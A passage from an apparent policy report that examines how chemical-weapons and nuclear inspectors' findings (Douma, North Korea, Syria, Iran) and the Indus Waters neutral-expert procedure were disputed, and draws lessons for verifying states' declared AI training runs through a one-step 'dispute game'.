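The inspectors had to make several inferences to get from these compounds to a weapon. Bornyl chloride forms when hydrogen chloride reacts with a substance in conifer wood. Chlorine gas gives off hydrogen chloride, but so do two other poison gases, phosgene and cyanogen chloride. Neither of those should produce trichlorophenol, so neither could have been the only chemical present. Household bleach can produce trichlorophenol too, but the inspectors saw no sign of bleaching. They concluded that the chemical was "likely molecular chlorine" (chlorine gas) and that the cylinders were a "possible" source.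 Together with the witnesses' accounts and the calculations about the cylinders, this gave them "reasonable grounds" to say that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, though their mandate did not allow them to say who.

### What Syria and Russia disputed

Both governments sent written objections, which the OPCW (2019) published with the secretariat's replies.

| Objection | Secretariat's reply | Subject of the dispute |
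|---|---|---|
| In 33 environmental samples, the two laboratories' results for chlorinated compounds matched only once (Russia) | Each laboratory's findings count as factual | Laboratory result |
| The mission split the samples in the Netherlands and gave Syria its share only after six months (Russia) | The agreed terms do not say where or when to split them | Custody |
| Some samples came from unnamed witnesses (both) | Custody began on receipt, and the mission weighed earlier gaps; it protects witnesses' identities | Custody |
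| Traces of the explosive TNT suggest that a blast made the hole above the bed (Russia) | After weeks of fighting, TNT was to be expected in many samples | Inference |
| The cylinder on the bed was not leaking, yet the wood under it was the most contaminated (Syria) | It had leaked before the inspectors arrived, more than two weeks after the incident | Inference |
| Gas escaping through a three-centimeter opening on an upper floor could not have killed so many people below (Russia) | The mission did not try to relate the deaths to the amount of gas | Inference |

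The secretariat should have explained the mismatch raised in the first objection. It may well have an innocent explanation, since two pieces cut from the same plank can hold different amounts of a compound, and laboratories differ in what they search for. The secretariat's replies about TNT and the leak are more convincing.

Russia's main argument concerned the fall. Syrian helicopters fly at 2,000 meters or more over towns, it said, and a cylinder dropped from there would hit the roof at about 200 meters per second and do far more damage than the inspectors saw. That speed is what the formula for a fall without air resistance gives:

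$$v=\sqrt{2gh}=\sqrt{2\times 9.8\times 2000}\approx 198 \text{ m/s}.$$

By a rough estimate, air resistance would keep a 130-kilogram cylinder of this size from going much beyond 70 meters per second if it fell sideways, though it could fall a good deal faster nose first. Russia had inferred from the mission's diagrams that the experts assumed speeds of 30 to 60 meters per second. The secretariat did not bring up air resistance in its reply, but said its experts had calculated backward from the damage and had assumed nothing about an aircraft or its height.

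Russia questioned the laboratories' work and the handling of the samples, but at the end of its comments it wrote that it "does not challenge" the findings on the possible presence of chlorine gas on the cylinders. It held that someone had placed the cylinders by hand to stage an attack. Its conclusion therefore depended on an inference about how the cylinders got there.

Critics outside government also attacked the inference. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that the mission attributed everything to a chemical attack without considering competing explanations, and merged all the testimony into one account without analyzing the discrepancies. The first charge goes too far, since the report discusses other gases and bleach, and its annexes consider whether an explosion caused the hole in the terrace. But the report does not state and test the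 hypothesis that the incident was staged. The second charge is partly fair. The report includes medical staff who said their patients' symptoms did not fit a chemical attack, but it leaves readers to weigh these accounts against the others.

### The dissent inside the secretariat

In May 2019, a group of British academics published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from an aircraft. That November, WikiLeaks released a June 2018 email in which another inspector protested that a draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine gas and left out how low the measured concentrations were.

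The OPCW hired outside investigators to look into the leak and published their conclusions in February 2020. The investigators found that both men had broken the confidentiality rules. They said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and was not a member of the mission, which he disputes. The other inspector was a member but never went to Douma, and he left the organization months before the mission finished. Director-General Fernando Arias said that the two were not whistleblowers and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

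The inquiry determined who had broken the rules but did not address how the cylinders got there. The two dissenters disputed their colleagues' inferences but did not accuse the laboratories of inventing results. If the secretariat had published Henderson's calculation in 2019 with a point-by-point reply, readers could have compared the two. Because it was leaked instead, it looked like something the organization had wanted to hide, and Russia repeatedly drew attention to it at the UN.

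### Who may name the perpetrator

For a time, a separate body could assign blame. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW in August 2015, with Russian and American support. The fact-finding mission established whether an attack had taken place, and the mechanism then tried to identify who was responsible. The Trench, a website about chemical and biological weapons, reports that the mechanism corrected some of the mission's findings but confirmed most, and usually blamed Syrian forces.

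The mechanism's mandate was due for renewal in November 2017. On October 24, two days before its final report was due, the United States proposed extending the mandate for another year. Eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted in favor, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia, whose vote vetoed the proposal, argued that the Council should assess the final report before discussing renewal, according to China Daily's *Security Council fails to adopt US-drafted resolution on chemical attacks probe* (2017).

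The final report held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial reform of the process. In mid-November it vetoed two more extensions. A rival draft from Bolivia received four votes in favor and seven against, with four abstentions, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The mechanism closed on November 17.

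Because the mandate expired by default, Russia could end it just by blocking its renewal. A permanent mandate would have survived these votes, because ending it would have required a resolution that the Western members could veto.

Britain and eleven other countries then took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. They requested a special session of the Conference, and the required third of the members agreed (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On June 27, 2018, the Conference instructed the secretariat to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, the Conference rejected five proposed amendments before adopting the decision by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

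The Conference needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, not counting abstentions. The proposal received 82 of 106 votes, or 77%. Had abstentions counted, it would have received 62% and failed. In November, Russia and its allies tried to curb the new power and lost by 82 votes to 30, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported.

Russia maintains that the decision was *ultra vires*, meaning the Conference had no legal power to take it. It argues that only the Security Council may assign blame for such attacks, and that giving the secretariat a new function requires an amendment to the Convention. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so any member state could have blocked the change.

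The supporters relied on Article VIII of the Convention, which makes the Conference responsible for overseeing the treaty and reviewing compliance. They could also cite the rules for investigating alleged use, which already require inspectors to report any information that might help identify a weapon's origin. The 2018 decision uses nearly the same words in its request for "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

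The decision's supporters have the better case on the text of the Convention. Reporting facts about a weapon's origin is close to what the Convention already required, and the decision left member states to rule on compliance. But the organization's inspectors did not name perpetrators when Russia joined, and a majority changed that over Russia's objection during a war in which its ally was the main suspect.

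### The attribution report of January 2023

The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. In its third report (OPCW, 2023), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian Air Force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders on Douma.

The team separately tested whether the incident had been staged. It had a third designated laboratory analyze a piece of concrete from the room under the roof cylinder, and the laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in it. Bleach can add three chlorine atoms to a phenol molecule, but there is no example in the scientific literature of it adding a fourth. Certain pesticides contain tetrachlorophenol, but always together with pentachlorophenol, which was missing from the samples.

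This evidence was stronger than that of 2019 but had some weak points. Someone outside the OPCW had collected the concrete on April 8, and it did not reach a designated laboratory until July 24. The team says it reconstructed the chain of custody. It also relied on a pillow cover and paint chips that the inspectors had taken from the second building, which contained the same compound. The 2019 report had also listed tetrachlorophenol, among several pesticides, in dust from the hospital tunnel, so the presence of tetrachlorophenol alone proves little.

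The pattern across the samples is more persuasive. Chlorine gas is 2.5 times as heavy as air, and wood near the floor had absorbed more of it than wood two meters up. Concrete near the roof cylinder contained more heavily chlorinated compounds than concrete from the street. Anyone faking this with bleach would have had to apply different strengths in different places without knowing where the inspectors would sample. Chemists did not generally know at the time that chlorine leaves both bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol in conifer wood.

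To study how the cylinders fell, the team commissioned drop trials from two institutions and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. Its case against the Syrian Air Force also rested on flight data and witnesses. Oñate (2023), who headed the team, said in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* that the flight data placed at least five helicopters of the right type over Douma at the time of the attack.

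Syria did not let the team visit the site. The team could not examine the cylinders either. In 2018 Syria had told the OPCW that it was keeping them in a secure place, but in July 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed. Syria did not answer the team's questions. Russia replied that the 2018 decision was invalid and that it therefore had no duty to cooperate.

Oñate said that the team drew no inference from Syria's silence. This protected the report from accusations of guessing, but it also meant that withholding evidence did not count against Syria in the findings, whereas a party that does not answer in a dispute game loses.

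Syria denied the findings, according to Sight Magazine's *Syria denies OPCW's findings on chemical weapon attack in 2018*. By then the two sides disagreed about both the OPCW's conclusion and its authority to reach one. Russia's legal position meant it did not have to address the new chemical evidence.

### From findings to a compliance decision

The team makes findings of fact and says it has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. The member states made such a decision based on its first report, from April 2020, in which the team blamed the Syrian Air Force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organization.

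The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. If abstentions had counted, this vote too would have fallen short of two thirds, at 64%. Many governments evidently did not want to take sides, even after the secretariat had published its evidence.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Arias met the new leaders in Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites the next month. The organization believed the old program might have left traces at more than a hundred places, many times the number Assad's government had declared. The new authorities promised to cooperate and to destroy whatever remained. Syria stopped contesting the inspectors' authority because its government changed, not because of any laboratory result. Inspectors may still find documents and witnesses, but nobody can examine the destroyed cylinders again.

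### What this implies for a one-step check

The one-step check is the closest equivalent to the laboratory result, and it should be harder to dispute. Hashed data can be copied without loss, so State A, State B and the referee would all work on identical inputs, whereas no two splinters of wood are alike. If the parties have fixed the rounding, two honest machines cannot disagree in 32 cases out of 33.

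The proficiency tests would also work well for a referee of AI training claims. The two states could send the referee practice disputes with known answers, mixed in with the real ones, and suspend it after a single wrong result. This would catch a faulty machine, though probably not one rigged to give a false result in one particular case.

Custody would remain a problem in another form, because a commitment fixes State A's record but does not show that State A wrote all of it. State A could say that State B's hackers had planted the false step, much as Syria said that rebels had staged the attack. Investigating such a claim might take years. A treaty could instead hold State A responsible for everything it commits to, but give it a short period to report a break-in before State B chooses what to check.

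The worst disputes over Douma were about inferences. AI inspectors would also have to make inferences, such as whether a faulty chip caused a false training step. The two states have an advantage over the OPCW because they can agree beforehand on what a mismatch means. They might let State A blame a fault only if rerunning the training from the last good checkpoint produces nearly the same weights. They should also require the inspectors to publish any dissenting calculation alongside the majority's, with secrets removed.

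Russia accepted that chlorine might have been present but still rejected the report, so agreement on a calculation would not by itself make State A accept a ruling. The treaty would have to name the body that draws the conclusion and give it a mandate that does not lapse when one side refuses to renew it. The OPCW's members added the power to draw such conclusions later, by majority vote, but that would probably not work here, because the two rivals are unlikely to join an agency in which other countries can outvote them.

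## How findings of the nuclear inspectors were contested

The IAEA's inspectors check a government's account of its own nuclear material by looking for anything that contradicts it. This is closer to checking an AI training claim than the chemical weapons inspectors' work in Douma was, because the accused government has already put its version on record. In Douma, the inspectors had to reconstruct the events of one evening. The IAEA found contradictions in North Korea and Iran, and it found a building in Syria that the government should have declared. All three governments rejected the findings.

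### From a declaration to the Security Council

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

1. The country declares its nuclear material and facilities.
2. Inspectors measure and sample the material and compare the results with the declaration.
3. The IAEA's secretariat assesses any differences and asks the country to explain them. If the answers are inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may include places that the country never declared.
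4. The Director General reports unresolved differences to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
5. The Board decides by majority vote whether the country is in non-compliance. No member has a veto.
6. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires it to tell all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The Board can also make a weaker finding, that the agency cannot rule out that the country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. This finding does not require proof that any material is missing.

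A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a country declares 10 kilograms of plutonium and hides another 5 in a tunnel. Inspectors who weigh the declared plutonium will find 10 kilograms, so the declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can check correctness at the places the country shows them, but to check completeness they have to search for others. In AI training, a dispute game tests whether State A's record of a declared run is correct. If State A also trained a second model in secret, that record could still be correct, but State A's declarations would be incomplete.

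Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the agency's members have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance, and that the term does not appear in the treaty or the safeguards agreements. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2011 that a strict definition might show cheats how to stay just within the rules. But without a definition, each government on the Board can apply its own standard of proof.

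### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990, from the used fuel of one reactor. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies between this account and the inspectors' findings began to emerge in July 1992.

Plutonium carries traces of its own history. One form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating the plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 starts again from zero. After $t$ years it is

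$$e^{\lambda t}-1, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 2}{14.3},$$

or about 10% after two years and 16% after three. A laboratory can therefore tell apart two batches separated a year apart.

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, described the results to the Security Council in a briefing that the agency published (1993). The analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Blix compared the waste and the declared plutonium to "two gloves which don't match", because the waste pointed to undeclared plutonium and the plutonium to waste that North Korea had not shown. The analyses did not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

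The inspectors looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. The United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two likely storage sites, according to the United Nations. Agency officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-story building with military equipment in it. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower story, which landscaping had since concealed. At the other site, somebody had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

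On February 9, 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of both sites, the first such request for undeclared locations. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On February 25 the Board looked at the pictures in a closed session and called for access without taking a vote. North Korea announced on March 12 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the Board found it "in non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement" by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya opposed and four abstentions.

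The finding came 51 days after the request for a special inspection and about nine months after the first inconsistencies. It did not get the inspectors into the two sites, and by December they had done no work in the country for about three months, the IAEA reported.

This was the strongest of the three cases because the contradiction was in material North Korea itself had handed over. A dispute game also depends on finding a contradiction in State A's own record, and it has the same limitation. The one-step check can prove that step 612,407 is false, but it cannot show whether State A hid ten extra steps there or a million.

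### Syria's destroyed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The United States alleged that it was a nuclear reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Agency inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. They found man-made uranium particles, which Syria blamed on the Israeli missiles. Syria then refused to let the inspectors see other locations or to discuss the site in any detail.

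In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor and should have been declared". The Board repeated that wording in its resolution of June 9, three years after the inspectors' visit (IAEA, 2011). Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that the resolution passed by 17 votes to 6. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* reports that China and Russia were among those voting against, eleven countries abstained and one was absent. Fewer than half of the Board's members therefore voted for the finding.

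Several non-aligned countries objected that "very likely" was too weak a basis for finding Syria non-compliant. KUNC (2011) reported that Yukiya Amano, then Director General, admitted the agency lacked "absolute proof" but thought its evidence solid enough to act on. He was probably right, because Syria had prevented the inspectors from getting better evidence, and demanding certainty would have rewarded that obstruction. But the objectors also had a point, because no rule specified how sure the agency had to be.

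Later samples supported the agency's judgment. In September 2025, 14 years after the vote, the IAEA reported on samples it had taken in 2024 at three places thought to be connected with Dair Alzour. At one of them it found many man-made particles of natural uranium, some consistent with an early stage of making reactor fuel. Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain the particles, and it allowed further sampling. The particles came from a related site, so they do not prove what the destroyed building was.

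### Iran's undeclared sites

The Board had found Iran in non-compliance before, in September 2005, and referred it to the Security Council five months later. In December 2015, after Iran had signed a nuclear deal with six powers, the Board closed its consideration of Iran's past activities. New questions came up in 2019 about four places that Iran had never declared, after Israel had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents.

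The table draws on IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, and on Iran's published reply to a longer report issued that May.

| Site | What the inspectors found | The agency's assessment | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | No new samples, because the site had been leveled by 2004 | Iran drilled and processed undeclared uranium metal | The city had needed the land for a road |
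| Marivan | Uranium particles, 2020 | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | An old mine where workers destroyed faulty munitions |
| Varamin | Uranium particles, 2020 | A pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | A sodium sulfate works; later, sabotage |
| Turquzabad | Several types of uranium particles, 2019 | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Warehouses and scrap; later, sabotage |

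The agency also found that uranium was missing from the accounts of experiments at an Iranian laboratory between 1995 and 2000, and that measurement errors could not explain the gap. It stopped pursuing the Lavisan-Shian case in 2022 and the Marivan case in 2023 without changing its view of what Iran had done at either site.

On May 31, 2025, Grossi reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. These sites were part of a "structured" nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The agency had no credible indications that such a program still existed.

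In a resolution on June 12, the Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate on the undeclared material and sites constituted non-compliance. The finding came about six years after the agency's first questions. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, the Saudi Gazette reported.

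The Board had ruled on Iran's failure to explain activities from two decades earlier. Alvira stresses that such a finding does not confirm a secret weapons program. Israel nevertheless attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed the strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war.

The attacks made the inspectors' position much worse. On June 12 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

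Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran canceled the agreement after the agency's Board passed a critical resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war with the United States and Israel broke out in February 2026. In June the Board repeated its finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

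The statute requires the Board to report to the Security Council, but the Board put this off several times to give Iran more time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on September 9, 2026, fifteen months after the original finding. This time 23 members voted in favor, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

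Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and said the war made inspections "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical reason prevented the inspectors from returning. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

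Najafi's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to bombed buildings in a country at war, but it cannot explain Iran's conduct between 2019 and the first attack. Iran could also say where its uranium is without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel.

### Intelligence from an accuser

In both North Korea and Iran, another government's intelligence helped the inspectors decide where to look. North Korea cited this as a reason to refuse the special inspection. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore information about the two sites. It added that military sites were not exempt from inspection.

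Iran set out the objection at greater length in its reply to the May 2025 report, which the agency circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It made three main complaints:

- The information came from Israel, which had attacked Iran and assassinated its nuclear scientists.
- The documents and photographs were forgeries, or too poor to prove anything.
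- The agency had made some accusations for the first time in the report, without showing Iran the evidence or asking for its answer.

The agency considers it essential to evaluate all relevant information, because it has to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. It says it gave Iran detailed information along with its questions in 2019. It also took its own samples wherever it could. Inspectors collected the particles at Turquzabad themselves, so that evidence did not depend on a photograph from an enemy, which could have been forged.

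This answer is convincing for Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran blamed saboteurs for the particles there, but sabotage would not explain why somebody scraped and landscaped the ground at Turquzabad in the months before the inspectors arrived. Iran said a tenant had made minor changes at the landlord's request. At Lavisan-Shian, nothing was left to sample, so the agency had to rely much more on documents, and Iran's complaint is stronger there.

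The objection would be harder to answer between State A and State B, because the accuser would also be the main source of intelligence. A treaty could let the inspectors use State B's intelligence to choose where to look, but require them to base findings only on what they measured or saw for themselves. Under this rule, State A could avoid a finding by demolishing a secret data center before inspectors reached it. But the rule would also stop State B from winning a case with forged documents, and State A would be unlikely to sign without that protection.

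Spying can also help the accused. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the agency obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential agency documents, including questions for upcoming inspections. The sampling scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has a similar weakness. State B chooses its secret random number before training starts, so State A has months to steal it and learn which steps State B will check. A safer scheme would have the two states generate the number jointly, as they would for the gateway's packet headers, and only after State A has committed to its whole record.

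### Which of these problems a dispute game could solve

| | North Korea | Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Plutonium and waste that did not match | One visit to a cleared site, images and other information | Uranium particles at three undeclared sites |
| Access | Declared plant, but neither suspected waste site for sampling | One visit | Three of four sites, all after alterations or demolition had begun |
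| Time from first doubts or visit to finding | 9 months | 3 years | 6 years |
| For, against, abstaining | 28–2–4 | 17–6–11 | 19–3–11 |

The case with the best measurements also had the fastest decision and the largest majority. Three cases are too few to show that better measurements caused this, especially since the North Korean vote came soon after the Cold War, when the great powers were less divided. If the IAEA's Board used the OPCW's rule, which requires two thirds of all council members, a resolution would need 24 votes. Only the resolution on North Korea would have passed, and even the September 2026 vote to report Iran would have fallen one vote short.

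A dispute game would improve the measurement most. If State A falsified its record of a declared run, the one-step check would give a definite answer, so nobody would have to argue about what "very likely" means. The parties could define a violation in advance as a step that does not follow from the one before, apart from any exception for faulty chips. The Carnegie Endowment's worry about showing cheats the limits of a definition matters less here, because exact arithmetic leaves no margin to exploit.

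A dispute game could also make obstruction less useful. In all three cases the Board could treat a failure to declare or cooperate as a violation in itself. But the IAEA has no fixed deadline for such a finding, and Iran used this to delay one for years. In a dispute game, State A would lose when its time ran out.

The treaty would still need an exception for war. North Korea cited a "state of semi war" when it turned inspectors away, and Iran had actually been bombed. Unlike a uranium stockpile, a digital record can be copied, so State A could keep an encrypted copy in another country. If bombs destroyed the data center, the check could continue with the copy, as long as State A still had the key and was willing to use it. The commitments would remain valid even if inspectors stayed away for a year, but they would not show what State A had done on unmonitored machines in the meantime.

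The dispute game is much less useful for checking completeness, which was the central problem in Iran. It can expose a secret training run only if State A uses the resulting weights in a declared run, as in the earlier example of the hidden million steps. Doing so leaves a false step in the declared record, much as North Korea's secret plutonium showed up in its declared waste. If State A keeps the secret model separate, its declared record will pass every test.

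Inspectors may also find less at an abandoned data center than they did at Varamin, where uranium particles were still detectable about 17 years after the plant closed. Once State A had removed the chips and shredded the drives, inspectors probably could not tell from the empty hall what had been trained there. They would have to look for the site while it was running, by its power use, cooling and chip purchases, and State B's intelligence agencies would probably notice these signs first.

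A dispute game would not have changed the politics of the Board either. Its members had already made the finding that, under the statute, required them to report Iran to the Security Council, so they did not need a better measurement. They delayed the report to give Iran more time to change course, and a more exact finding would not have helped them decide how long to wait.

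## Neutral experts, arbitrators and joint commissions

Governments have also settled technical disagreements without an inspection agency like the OPCW or the IAEA. They have used joint commissions, a shared data center, tribunals and, for the Indus rivers, a single engineer. The engineer's job is the closest precedent for the referee in a dispute game.

### Commissions without a referee

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with complaints under the 1972 SALT agreements, which limited their missiles and missile defenses. Each government appointed its own delegation. The delegations met privately in Geneva and could act only if both agreed.

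The commission worked when the accused side was willing to give way. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a large radar that American satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Both sides agreed on where the radar was, but the Soviet delegation said it was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989, after a change of policy in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

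Later treaties kept the consensus rule. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues report in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the START I commission met several times a year and that the two countries resolved their disputes there or through diplomatic channels. Its successor under the 2011 New START treaty did not meet after October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. A two-party commission cannot meet if either side refuses to attend, and New START's was still idle when the treaty expired in February 2026.

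State A and State B could still use a commission to agree on the program and rounding rules before training starts. But after a failed one-step check, State A's delegation could refuse to agree that anything was wrong.

### Data without a verdict

The organization set up under the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty runs an International Data Centre in Vienna. The center collects data from more than 300 stations that detect shaking in the ground, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles. Computers list possible events within hours, analysts correct the list, and the center filters out events that look natural, such as earthquakes too deep for anyone to have drilled there. Member states receive both the analysis and the raw data. They appoint the head of the secretariat, who employs the analysts, but they make the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear test themselves.

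The center detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 without having to accuse anyone. North Korea announced the explosions itself, so this was not a hard test of the center's neutrality. A better test came in August 2019, when several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data for a time after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range near Nyonoksa. The center could do little about it. The treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so the center also cannot send inspectors to a suspected site.

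Even so, the center has worked for more than two decades without a treaty in force, which suggests that rivals can share a data service before they agree on anything more. An AI version could likewise report the results of rerun training steps without giving a verdict. The missing verdict would matter less than it does for underground explosions, where the cause has to be inferred from a tremor, but someone would still have to explain why two outputs differed.

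### An engineer for the Indus dams

India and Pakistan gave more power to an outsider in the 1960 *Indus Waters Treaty*. The treaty leaves the three western rivers of the Indus system mainly to Pakistan. India, which lies upstream, may build hydroelectric plants on them, but only within design limits that restrict how much water it can hold back. The treaty provides three successive stages for resolving a disagreement about a plant.

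1. **Question.** It goes to the Permanent Indus Commission, which consists of one commissioner from each country, ordinarily a senior engineer. They try to agree.
2. **Difference.** If they fail, either commissioner can send the matter to a neutral expert, provided he thinks it falls under a list of 23 subjects. One of these is whether a plant's design meets the treaty's criteria.
3. **Dispute.** If the matter is not on the list, or the expert decides that it belongs elsewhere, the governments negotiate. Either can then have a Court of Arbitration set up.

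The rules for the expert appear in a later ruling, *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025), published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that provides staff and records for such cases. The expert must be a highly qualified engineer, and the governments have a month to agree on one. If they don't, a person or body they have named in advance chooses, or else the World Bank does after consulting both governments. One government therefore cannot keep the post empty by refusing every candidate. The expert's decision is final and binding, but only for the plant in question, and he can deal with financial compensation only if both governments ask him to.

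Nobody used this procedure for 45 years, until Pakistan objected to the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the World Bank announced that the treaty required it to comply with Pakistan's request, so the two countries did not have to agree that the case was suitable. Dawn also reported that the Bank named Raymond Lafitte, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, as the neutral expert.

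Lafitte ruled in February 2007, less than two years after the Bank's announcement. He accepted India's most important point, that the dam needed gated spillways. But he made India lower the top of the dam by 1.5 meters and raise the water intakes by three. He also cut the pondage, the water a plant may store to even out its power output, by 13%, from 37.5 to 32.56 million cubic meters. Pakistan's figure of 6.22 million would have been a cut of 83%. Both governments accepted the decision, and India finished the dam.

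India and Pakistan never agreed on the decision's reasoning. Pakistan's commissioner later said that Lafitte's method of calculating pondage had "a major flaw", though he agreed that the decision was binding for Baglihar. India wanted to use the method as a guideline for other plants. Limiting the decision to one dam probably made it easier for Pakistan to accept, but it also meant that the two countries could have the same argument about the next dam.

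### Two referees for the same dams

India and Pakistan also disagreed over whether a neutral expert or a court should settle their disputes about two more plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. Pakistan had already taken other questions about Kishenganga to a seven-member Court of Arbitration, which gave its final award in December 2013, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources. In 2009 Pakistan had left the plant's design out of that case because it considered the matter "of a technical nature" and meant to send it to a neutral expert. In July 2015 it asked for an expert on both plants. Seven months later it withdrew the request, saying the issues were "substantially, if not predominantly, legal in nature", and in August 2016 it asked for a court. India asked for an expert that October.

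The treaty covers only half of this situation. The steps that lead to a court do not apply to a difference "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert". India relied on that clause, while Pakistan argued that its own request had come first. According to the World Bank, both requests concerned the designs of the same two plants. The Bank had no power to choose between them and feared contradictory rulings. In December 2016 it paused both procedures, and they stayed paused for almost six years. Pakistan objected that nothing in the treaty allowed the pause. The treaty's appointment rule was meant to stop either government from blocking an appointment, but it did not protect against delay by the appointing authority.

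In October 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino, a dam engineer, as neutral expert and Sean Murphy, a law professor, as chair of a new court. The Tribune reported that the Bank still thought running both processes at once posed "practical and legal challenges". India called the court illegal and left its two seats empty. The court went ahead with five members. Pakistan had appointed two of them, and outsiders, including the president of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States, had appointed the other three.

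Pakistan then argued that Lino could answer only technical questions, and that the questions before him were about how to interpret the treaty. He rejected this in January 2025. He pointed out that the word "technical" does not appear in the list of 23 subjects, so his authority to answer a question depends only on whether it is on the list. The treaty requires India to build outlets consistent with "sound and economical design", and no engineer can apply those words without interpreting them. Lino could therefore interpret the treaty as needed for these two plants, but he could not make general rulings.

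His reasoning is convincing. Almost any technical rule contains a word that a lawyer can dispute, so if such disputes were enough to take a case away from the expert, he would have almost none left. Pakistan had earlier called nearly the same questions technical, but it came to see a court as a better place to raise them. Lino's explanation was that a court's interpretation could set the rules for all of India's planned dams on the western rivers, whereas his own decision would cover only two.

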